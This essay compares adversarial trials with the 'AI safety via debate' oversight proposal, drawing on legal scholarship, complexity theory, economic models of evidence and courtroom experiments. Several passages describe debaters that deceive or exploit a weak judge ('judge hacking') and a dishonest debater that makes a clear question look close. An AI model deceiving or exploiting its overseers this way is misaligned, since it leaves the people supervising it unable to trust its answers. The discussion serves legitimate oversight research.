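# Adversarial trials and AI safety via debate: what each shows about the other

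## How an adversarial trial and an AI debate work

An adversarial trial is the usual way of deciding disputed facts in common-law countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom. The opposing parties gather and present the evidence, and a judge or jury that took no part in the investigation decides what happened. AI debate, first proposed in 2018, is a method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems argue over a question, a less capable judge picks the winner, and developers use the verdicts to train the systems. Researchers also use "debate" for a different technique, in which several models discuss a problem and vote. Both trials and AI debate rest on the hope that someone who could not find the truth alone can find it by watching two well-informed opponents challenge each other's claims.

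### The trial

In *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, the legal scholar Damaska imagines a manslaughter case arising from reckless driving. Someone has to establish how fast the car was going, what the traffic signals showed and who was driving. Under adversarial procedure, the parties do this. Police and prosecutors build the case against the driver, and the defence lawyer investigates separately. American professional standards require this defence investigation even if the client has admitted guilt to the lawyer, as Freedman points out in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*.

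At the trial, each lawyer opens by telling the court what the evidence will show. The prosecutor then calls witnesses, often after rehearsing the testimony with them, and questions them. The defence lawyer cross-examines each one, trying to cast doubt on the testimony or draw out facts that help the defence. When the defence calls its own witnesses, the roles reverse. Closing arguments follow, and then the fact-finder (the jury, or the judge if there is no jury) reaches a verdict. The prosecution has the burden of proof, so jurors must acquit the driver if they still have a reasonable doubt.

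The fact-finder mostly listens. A judge may question witnesses, but Damaska describes two limits on this. A higher court may reverse the judgment if the trial judge interferes too much, and a judge who arrives knowing nothing about the case has trouble thinking of good questions. The parties present the facts as "two alternating one-sided accounts."

Inquisitorial procedure, the continental European model, puts an official in charge of the inquiry. The judge comes to the trial with a file that summarises what the witnesses know, lets each witness tell the story with little interruption, and then asks most of the questions. The lawyers ask their questions last, when, in Damaska's account, little is left to ask.

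### The argument over truth

The standard case for the adversarial method is modest. In *The Adversary System and the Ethics of Advocacy*, Barrett (1962) called it a pragmatic assumption that the truth is somewhat more likely to come out if each side fights as hard as it can to get its best evidence before the court. Barrett also quoted a bolder version from the historian Macaulay, who thought the fairest decision came from two men arguing "as unfairly as possible" on opposite sides, because nothing important would then be overlooked.

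While that argument is about the supply of evidence, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller made one about the thinking of the person deciding. It appeared in the 1958 report of the Joint Conference on Professional Responsibility, a body set up by American lawyers and law schools. Fuller worried that anyone who hears a dispute without help from partisan advocates will soon recognise a familiar pattern, label the case accordingly, and stop looking. Two advocates arguing for rival readings of the case keep the question open long enough for its unusual features to emerge. He thought good intentions don't prevent this error. An investigator who must build the case for each side and also choose between them will probably do one of those jobs half-heartedly.

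Jerome Frank, a federal appeals judge, attacked the adversarial trial in *Courts on Trial* (1949). He complained that lawyers who fight to win coach their own witnesses, make honest but nervous opposing witnesses look like liars, and spring surprises that leave no time for a reply. He compared this to throwing pepper in a surgeon's eyes during an operation.

Frankel (1975), who had been a trial judge for nine years, took the attack further in *The Search for Truth*. He argued that the system "rates truth too low." Paid partisans do most of the investigating, and the judge almost never learns what they chose to leave out. The tricks of cross-examination expose liars, but they work about as well against truthful witnesses. Frankel remarked that historians and doctors also search for facts but do not copy the method. When two parties flatly contradict each other, one of them must be wrong, so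 an advocate serves the truth not much more than half the time, and then only by coincidence. Frankel acknowledged that his factual claims came from observation and from talking to other judges. Neither his lecture nor Barrett's defence contains measurements.

Freedman, a scholar of legal ethics, answered Frankel largely on grounds other than accuracy. He saw the adversary system as a set of individual rights, such as the right to counsel and to confront witnesses, and thought that a lawyer who fights for a guilty client protects everyone else from a careless or malicious state. This may well be the best defence of the adversarial trial, but it doesn't support AI debate, where nobody is on trial and the only aim is accuracy. If common-law countries keep adversarial trials partly to protect liberty, the trials' survival for centuries is also weak evidence that their verdicts are usually right.

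### The debate game

Developers train AI systems in part by having people rate their outputs. This works for tasks that people can do themselves, and for some that they can judge but not do, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. It fails when an answer contains a flaw too subtle for the rater to notice, because training then favours answers that look right even if they are wrong. Researchers in the field of scalable oversight look for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot check unaided.

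In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) started from the idea of a system that points out flaws in answers. But an alleged flaw may be bogus or hard to judge, so something has to criticise the criticism, and so on. They proposed having two equally strong systems carry on this exchange in front of a person. They compared this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is good but can watch two champions play the game out from there and count the score at the end.

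The simplest version has these rules:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won. The instruction might be to pick whichever debater said the most useful true thing.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each to maximise its chance of winning.

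"AI safety via debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would choose Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which seems to settle it for Alaska. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater sees nothing more to say that would change the judge's mind and gives up. It doesn't end when the judge feels sure, because this judge would already have felt sure of Bali and then of Alaska.

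The debaters leave almost everything else about Alaska and Bali unsaid. Each picks the strongest available reply, so a short exchange follows a single line through a large tree of possible arguments. If both debaters are strong, the outcome of that line is evidence about the rest of the tree. A debater who switches answers halfway through ("Wait, no, Hawaii!") loses, because they have conceded that their earlier answer failed.

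After training, the developers can stop at the second step and take the answer without a debate. By then, the training debates will have taught the model to answer honestly, if they rewarded honest answers. Whether they do depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim.

### Where the two part ways

An advocate in court must argue the client's side. In the original debate game, neither debater has to defend a falsehood, since both may give the same true answer and compete to explain it better. The game therefore lacks the feature of trials that troubled Frankel most, and Irving and colleagues drew this contrast with legal argument themselves. Debaters still have an incentive to deceive, because they can win by fooling the judge. Irving and colleagues conceded that training a superhuman system to be convincing sounds a lot like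 training it to deceive. They kept the contest zero-sum anyway because, without an independent test of honesty, a bonus for two debaters who both seem honest would encourage them to agree on a consistent lie.

In most experiments, debaters do not choose which answer to defend. In their first test, a game about recognising handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues decided in advance which player would be honest and which would lie. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, likewise assigned one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. Assigning the answers lets researchers count how often the honest debater wins. But it also makes the experiments more like trials than the proposal is, so evidence from courtrooms bears more directly on the experiments than on a system in which debaters choose for themselves.

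In a trial, litigants hire the lawyers they can afford, so one side may have a better lawyer. An AI debate can use the same model on both sides, which gives the debaters equal ability, though one may still have the harder position to defend. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater read the other's internal computations from earlier turns, reasoning that an intentional lie would then be trivial to discover, though not always to refute. Trials have no equivalent, and a lawyer who knows that a client is guilty keeps that knowledge private.

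The debate game follows a single line of argument, and a debater can win by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's points. A jury in the manslaughter case may have to combine a shaky estimate of speed, a half-remembered signal and a blurred photograph. None of these proves much alone, and discrediting one should not decide the case. Irving and colleagues saw this problem and proposed that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater who made it had overstated it. They left open whether people can judge such debates well.

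Verdicts also serve different purposes. A court has to settle its dispute for good with the material at hand, as Barrett stressed, so that the people involved can get on with their lives. A single verdict in AI debate hardly matters, because the debaters learn from the pattern of rewards over many rounds. Random mistakes by the judge mostly add noise, but a consistent mistake is much worse because the debaters will learn to win by exploiting it, a failure called judge hacking.

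This contrast is one of degree, because trial verdicts can also train people, even with very few examples. Freedman reports that defence lawyers in one community kept telling juries that narcotics charges rested on the uncorroborated word of a single police officer. After four acquittals, the police began to back up their drug buys with hidden transmitters and marked money.

The last difference is in how well verdicts can be checked, which determines what anyone can learn from either institution. A court almost never finds out whether it was right. Damaska thought it was very hard even to say what reality real verdicts should be compared with, and recommended studying simulated trials instead. Debate researchers can start with questions whose answers they already know. Those answers are imperfect, since the debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment, who had read the stories in dispute,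 rated about 13% of the officially correct ones as arguable or wrong. Even so, courts have far less to check their verdicts against. When people use AI debate for its real purpose, on questions that nobody can check, they will lose this advantage and be in the same position as a court.

### Earlier comparisons

In their one paragraph on the law, Irving and colleagues considered human adversarial debate a useful analogy despite the differences. They thought legal argument was especially useful because experts explain technical matters to judges and juries who know nothing about them. They wrote that a better understanding of when such arguments reach the truth would help in designing debates between machines.

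Under American rules of evidence, judges may keep relevant evidence from a jury if it is much more likely to mislead than to inform. The designers of an AI debate could screen arguments in a similar way.

Michael and colleagues, whose human judges did better with two opposed advisers than with one, discuss the criticisms of adversarial trials more fully. They cover unequal skill, prosecutors with more money and better access to forensic laboratories than the defence, evidence withheld to surprise the other side at trial, proceedings so costly that defendants accept plea bargains instead, and facts distorted by hostile presentation. They thought AI debate could avoid some of these problems, because the same model can argue both sides and a long debate between AI systems is far easier to run than a long trial. They had no such answer to Frank's complaint about distorted facts, and called it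 an open question whether weighing two hostile versions leads to the truth in the limit.

They also considered the inquisitorial alternative, an AI that investigates neutrally and reports what it finds. They objected that developers would first have to train that AI to seek the truth, and nobody knows how to do this for answers that people cannot check. Debate is meant to solve that problem. The objection seems right. Inquisitorial courts depend, as Barrett put it, on the competence, thoroughness and fairness of their officials, and a state can select and discipline officials without knowing the right answer in every case. No one yet has comparable grounds for trusting an AI investigator. But the objection rules out only a neutral machine as the starting point, and a human judge can still do more than listen. Michael and colleagues let their judges question the debaters between rounds and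 decide when to stop.

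## Is lying harder than refuting a lie? Proofs about debate and economic models of trials

Irving and colleagues treated their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, as an empirical question for each setting. They did not prove it, but offered a theorem about an idealised debate as a reason for hope. By then, economists had spent three decades proving theorems about idealised trials, in which a judge has to rely on two parties who both want to win. The two sets of theorems mostly deal with different limits on the judge. In the debate theorem, the judge has all the facts but cannot do the reasoning (a skill gap), while in the economists' trials the judge can reason well enough but lacks facts that the parties have (an information gap).

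### Checking one step instead of all of them

The debate theorem comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory is needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. This is computer scientists' rough definition of a feasible computation. The debaters get unlimited computing power.

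What such a judge can decide depends on the help it gets. Alone, it can solve the problems in the class P. If an adviser gives it a proposed solution, such as a completed sudoku grid, it only has to check the solution, so it can handle the larger class NP. Adding an opponent lets it settle questions of the form "does Alice have a move that Bob can't answer?" As far as anyone knows, further turns let it decide still more. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, the judge can decide everything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go is in PSPACE if the game has a turn limit.

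Their example is counting prime numbers, which works the same way on a small scale. Six of the whole numbers from 0 to 15 are prime (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice says there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to seven. The lower half has four primes and the upper half two, so at least one figure must be false. If she claims four and three, Bob challenges the upper half. Alice splits it, claiming one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges 12 to 15, which has only one. Alice then claims one prime in the pair 12 and 13 and another in the pair 14 and 15. Bob challenges the last pair, and Alice has to name the prime. She says 15. The judge, who until now has only had to add, checks that 15 is 3 times 5, and Alice loses.

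If Alice had given the true total, all her later figures could have been true too, and Bob would have had nothing to attack. Halving sixteen numbers down to one takes four rounds. Doing the same with the numbers below 2<sup>100</sup>, roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros, takes only a hundred rounds, although nobody could check them all one by one.

The proof of the general theorem takes only two lines because it relies mostly on a textbook result about PSPACE. The proof also lets the designer choose a judge program to suit the problem, but human judges can't be designed that way. Irving and colleagues described the complexity results only as analogies.

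*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) is about how much of a debate the judge has to read. It treats a computation as a circuit of logic gates, each of which turns two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's message and three of Alice's bits (that gate's output and its two inputs). In a circuit of about a million gates, Bob needs 20 bits to name one, so the judge reads 23 bits. More generally, the paper proves that for any problem a debate of polynomial length can decide, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. It also proves that no protocol can do much better when the answer depends on every bit of the input.

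This kind of debate is like an audit in which a rival accountant chooses the line to check. The judge in this model knows what every gate is supposed to do, so Alice and Bob can disagree only about whether Alice followed the procedure, not about whether it was the right one. Disputes in court are rarely that well defined, and many of the questions for which developers want debate will not be either.

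### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The handwritten-digit game that Irving and colleagues reported beside the theorem was an early test of whether honesty has an advantage. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise digits from a few bright pixels chosen at random. With six such pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debate, both players saw the whole image and each claimed a digit. They then took turns revealing three pixels each, which they could choose but not fake. The judge sided with the honest player 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the judge's accuracy was 48.2% without debate and 85.2% with it.

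Part of this gain arises because the judge in the debate chose between two digits, while the unaided judge chose among ten. In another version, the liar did not have to commit to a digit, and won if the judge picked any wrong one out of ten. This is a fairer comparison, and the honest player still won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four, gains of 15 and 11.5 percentage points over the unaided judge. However, the scoring of the main version helped the liar in one respect, by counting a win for the liar if any of the nine possible lies would have worked.

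Most of the successful lies involved an 8 or a 9. For example, it was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that players could reveal only bright pixels. An honest player could otherwise have disproved an 8 by showing a dark pixel where the 8 needed a bright one.

The players in this game had information that the judge lacked, but they were not better reasoners in the sense that matters for the theorem. Irving and colleagues deliberately substituted an information advantage for a reasoning advantage, because AI systems in 2018 were weaker than people at most tasks. This makes the game look more like a trial than like the prime-counting debate. The players can hide evidence but cannot forge it, and each knows everything the other knows.

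### Silence as an admission

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts asked when competition between parties who can present only verifiable information reveals everything relevant. They found that it depends on how shrewd the judge is.

Sanchirico (2001), in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, illustrates the basic argument with a number between 1 and 10, which could be the damage to a car in thousands of dollars. The owner knows the true figure is 3 and wants the judge to believe it is higher. The owner may be vague but may not lie, so any range the owner reports has to include 3. If the judge awards the middle of the range, the owner will say "between 3 and 10" and collect 6.5. A sceptical judge instead counts vagueness against the owner, announcing in advance that the award will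 be the lowest figure in the range. The highest the owner can truthfully set that figure is 3, so the judge learns the truth. Economists call this the unravelling argument.

The trick works without an opponent, but only if the judge knows which way the owner wants to push the number and thinks through what vagueness implies. Suppose now that the driver who hit the car is also in court and has the same information. The owner shows that the damage is at least 3, and the driver shows that it is at most 3. The judge can now arrive at 3 by taking both statements at face value, without wondering why anyone left anything out. Any error hurts one of the parties, and that party can correct it. Milgrom and Roberts concluded that when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, the judge needs less prior knowledge and less strategic sophistication. This is probably the best support that legal economics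 offers for AI debate, where the judge is weaker than the debaters by design.

The same inference from silence also appears in a second game by Irving and colleagues, in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. Each may reveal one pixel during the debate. If Alice says that a certain spot is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can win at once by revealing that pixel. If he doesn't, the judge can take the spot to be green. The option to reveal one pixel therefore supports many claims that nobody checks. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie successfully in informal play, but they left a formal experiment for later.

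Rivalry alone does not produce this effect. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) describes two drug companies, each of which can publish full information about its own product or nothing. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well. If both companies stay silent, each sells to 25% of patients. If both publish, each sells to 34%. But a company that publishes alone sells to 20% while its silent rival sells to 40%, so neither publishes. If the two had formed a cartel, they would have told patients more. The problem disappears if each company can publish information about the other's drug, because each would want to do so. A debate protocol must therefore let each debater bring evidence against the opponent's answer as well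 as for its own, because two debaters who each promote only their own answer could leave the judge with very little information.

Real people are also less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. *Disclosure of information under competition* (Sheth, 2019) tested this in a laboratory with 173 people, most of them undergraduates. Senders drew a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. They earned more when a receiver guessed high, and the receiver earned more for guessing accurately. In theory, everyone with a 2 or more should reveal it. Senders with a 2 did so only 25% of the time, and those with a 3 did so 71%. When two senders with separate numbers competed for the receiver's preference, these figures rose to 41% and 85%. The receivers earned more, but they got no better at guessing hidden numbers.

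Sheth's competing senders could not expose each other, so they resemble the drug companies more than the owner and the driver. Competition still helped the receivers because it gave them more facts, though they remained as naive as before. This fits Milgrom and Roberts's view that competition can make up for a judge's lack of shrewdness.

### When silence may be innocent

The sceptical judge assumes that the silent party had evidence to show, but a driver may have no photographs, and a supplier may have lost a receipt. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, showed that the unravelling argument "has no force" if the judge cannot verify what a party knows. The judge can still learn something from silence, but how much depends on how likely the party was to have proof.

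In an example with invented figures, a supplier and a customer disagree about whether goods arrived on time, and the judge initially thinks on-time and late delivery are equally likely. The supplier has a signed receipt for 90% of on-time deliveries, but the customer can prove lateness for only 30% of late ones. In 100 such disputes, neither side will have proof in 40. The goods were on time in 5 of those and late in the other 35. A judge who finds for the customer whenever neither side has proof will therefore be wrong in only 5 of the 100 disputes.

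If an official investigator replaces the parties and is as well informed as they are on average, the investigator will find the proof 60% of the time, whichever party is right. In 40 of the 100 disputes, the investigator will find nothing. This time the lack of proof gives no hint about who is right, so the judge has to guess and will be wrong in about 20.

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, proved a more general result of this kind. Adversarial procedure beat inquisitorial procedure even though the arbitrator's own investigation was as informative, on average, as those of the parties. The advantage came from placing the burden of proof well, so that the arbitrator learned something even when neither party proved anything. In the 1996 draft, Shin traced it to increasing returns, meaning that the better informed a party already is, the more the arbitrator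 gains from a further improvement in that party's information. An investigator's information does not have increasing returns. In the delivery example, though, the judge has to know who would normally hold the proof. A judge who got this backwards and ruled for the supplier when nothing was proven would be wrong 35 times in 100.

Economists still start from this set-up. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models a trial in which searching for evidence costs money and may fail, and the court cannot tell a party who found nothing from one who is hiding something. It also covers a party who shows one genuine document and may be holding back a second that would reverse the conclusion.

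AI debate can be in a better position than a court here. Both players in the photograph game see the whole picture, so Bob can't claim not to know about the green spot. Two copies of one model with the same documents are similarly well matched, and a judge can infer a good deal from a missing quotation. AI debate is in a worse position when the dispute is about reasoning. A debater may leave an argument unanswered because the argument is sound or because its flaw was too hard to find, and the judge cannot tell which. Shin's objection then applies to AI debate too, on the questions where the judge most needs help.

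### Biased jurors and paid partisans

So far the judge has had no prejudices. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, modelled a civil trial in which the jurors start out leaning towards one side and treat the exhibits as a random sample of the evidence, although each party has picked exhibits that help its case. The jury still reaches the same decision as a fully informed one, as long as both parties choose to produce evidence.

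A simplified contest shows how that can happen. Suppose that two-thirds of the evidence in the world favours the plaintiff. Each side pays the same for every item it looks at, shows the helpful ones and hides the rest. The plaintiff has to look at one and a half items on average to find a helpful one, and the defendant three. The jury counts the exhibits and divides the money in dispute in the same proportion. If that money would pay for looking at 54 items, each side does best to look at 12. The plaintiff then shows eight exhibits and the defendant four, so the jury reaches the right answer of two-thirds simply by counting.

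If the jurors have a prejudice worth three exhibits to the plaintiff, the plaintiff does best to save some money and show only five, which brings the total back to eight against four. A prejudice worth ten exhibits would be too large to correct this way, because the plaintiff would show nothing and still receive too much.

Froeb and Kobayashi suggested that critics may have overstated the harm from juries' biases and rules of thumb. If the same were true of AI debate, judge hacking would be less of a threat, because the debater disfavoured by the judge's bias could outweigh it with better evidence. But the jury in their model misunderstands only how the parties selected the exhibits, while judge hacking can also exploit misreadings of the exhibits themselves. The disfavoured debater must also have evidence it can present. In the digit game, the judge's bias towards 8s persisted because the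 honest player was not allowed to show dark pixels.

The same two economists later reached a more cautious conclusion, that neither adversarial nor inquisitorial systems are always better. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a court that weighs each party's most favourable evidence against the other's with an idealised neutral investigator who averages a sample. The parties are better informed than the investigator, but the investigator is unbiased.

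None of this explains why anyone should pay people to take sides. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) offered a reason, which Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise. In their model, an employer needs information that takes effort to gather, cannot see how hard anyone works to gather it, and can make wages depend only on the final decision. A neutral investigator who finds one strong point for each side may leave the decision unchanged, as would one who did nothing, so the employer cannot reward the first without also rewarding the second. Two advocates with opposite stakes are easier to motivate, because each gets paid when the decision favours their side. Dewatripont and Tirole proved that hiring two advocates either produces more information or costs less in pay than hiring a neutral investigator.

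This gives a firmer basis to Fuller's suspicion that someone who has to build both cases will build one half-heartedly. It also describes an AI developer's position fairly well, since developers cannot easily see whether a model searched for the flaws in an answer, and in AI debate they base its reward on the verdict alone.

### What each theory proves and what it assumes

Every disclosure model above needs evidence that nobody can fake. Sanchirico points out that if the car's owner could lie, the owner would respond to the sceptical judge's announcement by reporting exactly 10. Making perjury a crime doesn't solve this, since somebody then has to prove the perjury. Irving and colleagues need the same assumption whenever the judge can't see the facts. They note that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. Their theorem needs only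 a weaker assumption. In the prime-counting game, Alice can lie in every round and still lose, because the judge can check the last number without trusting anyone.

In Sanchirico's own model, people can lie, but lying is expensive. Suppose it costs a firm $100,000 to obey a regulation. Proving compliance costs $20,000 if the firm complied and $140,000 if it has to fake the proof. If the fine is $130,000, a firm that broke the rule would rather pay it than fake the proof. Complying therefore saves the firm $110,000 at the hearing, slightly more than it costs, so the firm obeys. This model is the closest of these to the central claim about debate. But it compares the cost of lying with the cost of telling the truth, while debate depends on how hard it is to lie compared with refuting the lie.

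The theorem establishes that a false claim always has a refutation ending in a step the judge can check, but it assumes that Bob can find that refutation. Bob, for instance, always knew which half of Alice's range contained the false count. The theorem cannot show that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, for whom nothing is hard. A debater with limited power may be unable to locate the flaw in a long argument even when it knows the conclusion is false. Milgrom and Roberts's result also depends on the parties already having the relevant facts. Dewatripont and Tirole explain why an advocate would look for evidence, but not whether the advocate would find it.

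Under the debate theorem, a judge of modest ability is enough, provided the judge never makes a mistake about the final step. Irving and colleagues thought debate would work above some threshold of judging ability, but did not know whether people are above it. They worried about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because one already agrees with its conclusion. They also imagined a dispute over one lemma in a proof thousands of pages long, where even the last small inference might involve concepts the judge has never met. The economists prove that a judge sometimes doesn't need to be shrewd about the parties' motives. They assume, though, that the judge understands each exhibit, and a judge who misreads the repair bill will get the damages wrong no matter how much the owner and driver disagree.

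We can learn more from both theories about effort, but they count different people's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the judge's share of the work can be tiny, but they don't count the work Alice does to write out the entire computation. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that the judge can process everything without effort, so nobody can hide an opponent's evidence among useless messages. Other economists include the parties' costs, which affect what evidence reaches the court. In Emons and Fluet's *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (2009), testifying has a fixed cost, and exaggerating costs more the further a party strays from the truth. When the true damages are far from what the judge expected, the party they favour testifies and exaggerates. The judge, who knows what lying costs, subtracts the exaggeration and gets the amount right. When the true damages are close to the expected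 figure, neither party testifies, and the judge awards the expected figure, which is slightly wrong. In this model, a court that cares a great deal about accuracy does better if it orders the parties to testify.

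## Laboratory tests of adversarial and inquisitorial procedure

Psychologists began testing adversarial procedure in the early 1970s, before most of the economists' models existed. They staged small trials with students as lawyers, witnesses and judges. People still cite the results for and against adversarial trials, often without saying which of three things the researchers measured. Accuracy means the fact-finder got the facts right. Balance means the evidence reaching the fact-finder favored the same side as the evidence the lawyers had found. Perceived fairness is how fair people thought the procedure was. A procedure can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and the purpose of AI debate is accuracy.

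### A judge who expects guilt

In 1972 the psychologist John Thibaut, the law professor Laurens Walker and a graduate student, Allan Lind, tested Fuller's claim that having two advocates stops a judge from settling too early on a familiar pattern. College students had to decide whether a man in a tavern brawl had acted in lawful self-defence when he used force against someone who had attacked him. The experimenters first prejudiced half the students by reading them a series of cases in which the same sort of action had usually been unlawful, according to Diamond and Zeisel's 1977 review of Thibaut and Walker's book *Procedural Justice*.

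Every student then heard the same 50 short statements of fact, 25 on each side. In the adversarial version, two people sat at tables marked "prosecution" and "defense", and each read out one side's facts. In the other version, one person read out all 50, still sorted into two groups.

The number of speakers made no significant difference for unprejudiced students, but prejudiced students found the defendant guilty more often after hearing one speaker than after hearing two. According to Damaska, the gap was widest partway through, when they had heard only the facts against the defendant. Nobody had answered the prosecution by then, so rebuttal can't explain the gap. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people discount what a partisan tells them. The students may also have kept an open mind because they knew another speaker was coming, which is closer to Fuller's view.

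Fifty years later, Engel's survey of experiments, *Judicial Decision-Making* (2022), still cited this result as evidence that adversarial procedure reduces bias. Damaska accepted the result but denied that it had anything to do with truth. The experimenters had no independent standard for the right verdict, so the students who followed their prejudice may have been correct. A procedure that counteracts an expectation of guilt will produce fewer false convictions, but it may also produce more false acquittals. Damaska also pointed out that the students took every fact as given and asked no questions in either version, although questioning by the judge is the core of inquisitorial procedure. He thought the experiment looked more like closing arguments than the presentation of evidence.

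That objection makes the experiment a better model of AI debate than of a trial, since a debate judge mostly reads opposing arguments. The experiment also bears on the belief bias that worried Irving and colleagues. The single speaker presented both sides in full, much as a chatbot might list the points for and against, and so was not a consultant. The result is therefore a modest reason to prefer two opponents to a balanced summary when the judge already leans towards an answer. If Diamond and Zeisel are right about the cause, developers could get part of the benefit without a second debater by making it obvious to the judge that the adviser is partisan.

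### Searching harder with a weak case

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, studied lawyers rather than judges. They asked 104 first-year law students to investigate a similar case, in which a man stabbed his friend with a piece of glass after the friend had knocked him to the floor. The students had five chances to buy facts, and each extra fact cost more than the last. They paid in points, which they believed would affect their earnings. Half of them represented a client and expected more money if the client won. The other half were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and the verdict did not affect their pay. The experimenters also set the share of facts that helped the student's side at 25%, 50% or 75%.

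The students acting as clients' lawyers mostly did not investigate harder than those acting as the court's lawyers, although defenders of the adversarial trial usually say that partisans do. When half or more of the facts were favourable, the two groups bought about the same number. The clients' lawyers bought significantly more only when 25% were favourable, about 26 facts on average against 20. They then showed the judge almost nothing that hurt their clients, while the court's lawyers passed on roughly the mix they had found.

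Lind and colleagues combined the students into pairs to see what a judge would have received from both lawyers together:

| Lawyers | Found 50–50 | Found 25–75 |
|---|---|---|
| Both serve the court | 50–50 | 25–75 |
| One serves a client (this client's share first) | 60–40 | 33–67 |
| Both serve clients | 50–50 | 36–64 |

When two partisans opposed each other, the weaker case looked stronger than it was. Students with the weak case bought 27.5 facts on average, and students with the strong case bought 17. If each showed only the helpful ones, the judge would hear roughly seven facts for the weak side and thirteen for the strong side, a split of 35–65, which is very close to the one Lind and colleagues measured. Hiding unfavourable facts is not enough to explain this, because if both had bought the same number and hidden just as much, the split would have stayed at 25–75.

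Counting exhibits worked in the simplified contest based on Froeb and Kobayashi's model because both sides searched equally hard. The law students did not search equally hard, so a jury that counted their exhibits would have overrated the weaker side. Opposed partisans also gave the judge no more information than neutral lawyers did. In the lopsided cases, pairs of opposed partisans presented about 18 different facts and pairs of neutral lawyers about 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

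Lind and colleagues saw some value in the distortion. Evidence may look lopsided only because of what the lawyers happened to find first, and extra searching by the disadvantaged side then corrects for bad luck. They conceded that if the case really is lopsided, the stronger party will not get full credit for the strength of its case. This second possibility seems the greater worry for AI debate. When one answer is right and the other wrong, most of the evidence will often favour the right one, and a dishonest debater that searches harder can make the question look close.

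This experiment measured the balance of the evidence, not the accuracy of verdicts, because no judge decided a case. A judge who knew that one side had found 7 helpful facts in 27 attempts and the other had found 13 in 17 could allow for the difference. Courts rarely have this information, because lawyers keep their investigations private. Developers can record every search an AI debater makes and show the judge the totals, or give both debaters the same search budget.

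Diamond and Zeisel doubted that practising lawyers would behave like the students. A public defender with dozens of clients might give up on a hopeless case, seek a plea bargain, and spend the time on a winnable one. AI debaters don't have to ration their effort, so the finding may apply better to them than to lawyers. But it applies mainly when researchers assign the answers, because a debater free to choose can give the better-supported one.

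When only one lawyer in a pair was partisan, that lawyer's client gained between 8 and 13 percentage points, whether the evidence was balanced, unfavourable or favourable. This happened because the neutral lawyer reported facts for both sides and the partisan did not. An AI debate between a model trained to win and one trained to be candid could similarly favour the model trained to win.

### Witnesses and experts who take sides

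In the experiment by Lind and colleagues, the facts stayed the same whoever bought them, but a witness's account can change. Damaska had warned that a witness preparing with a lawyer may unconsciously fill gaps in memory with whatever suits the lawyer's case, and later mistake these additions for real memories. *Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence* (Sheppard and Vidmar, 1980) tested this in two studies with 52 and 51 witnesses, all psychology students. The witnesses watched a film of a fight, and another student, playing either a partisan or a neutral lawyer, interviewed each of them. They testified a week after seeing the film.

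In both studies, witnesses who had talked to a partisan lawyer slanted their testimony towards that lawyer's client. The slant also influenced people who heard the testimony and knew nothing else about the fight. But the effect depended heavily on the lawyer's personality. Partisan lawyers who scored low on Machiavellianism, a measure of willingness to manipulate others, often got testimony that hurt their own clients. Sheppard and Vidmar thought trained lawyers would probably have a larger effect than students, but noted that real courts may have safeguards their simulation lacked.

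Professionals can also favour the side they think has hired them. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, leading some to believe that they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts rated each offender on two standard risk scales, and those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average prosecution expert rated that offender as riskier than about 80% of the defence experts did.

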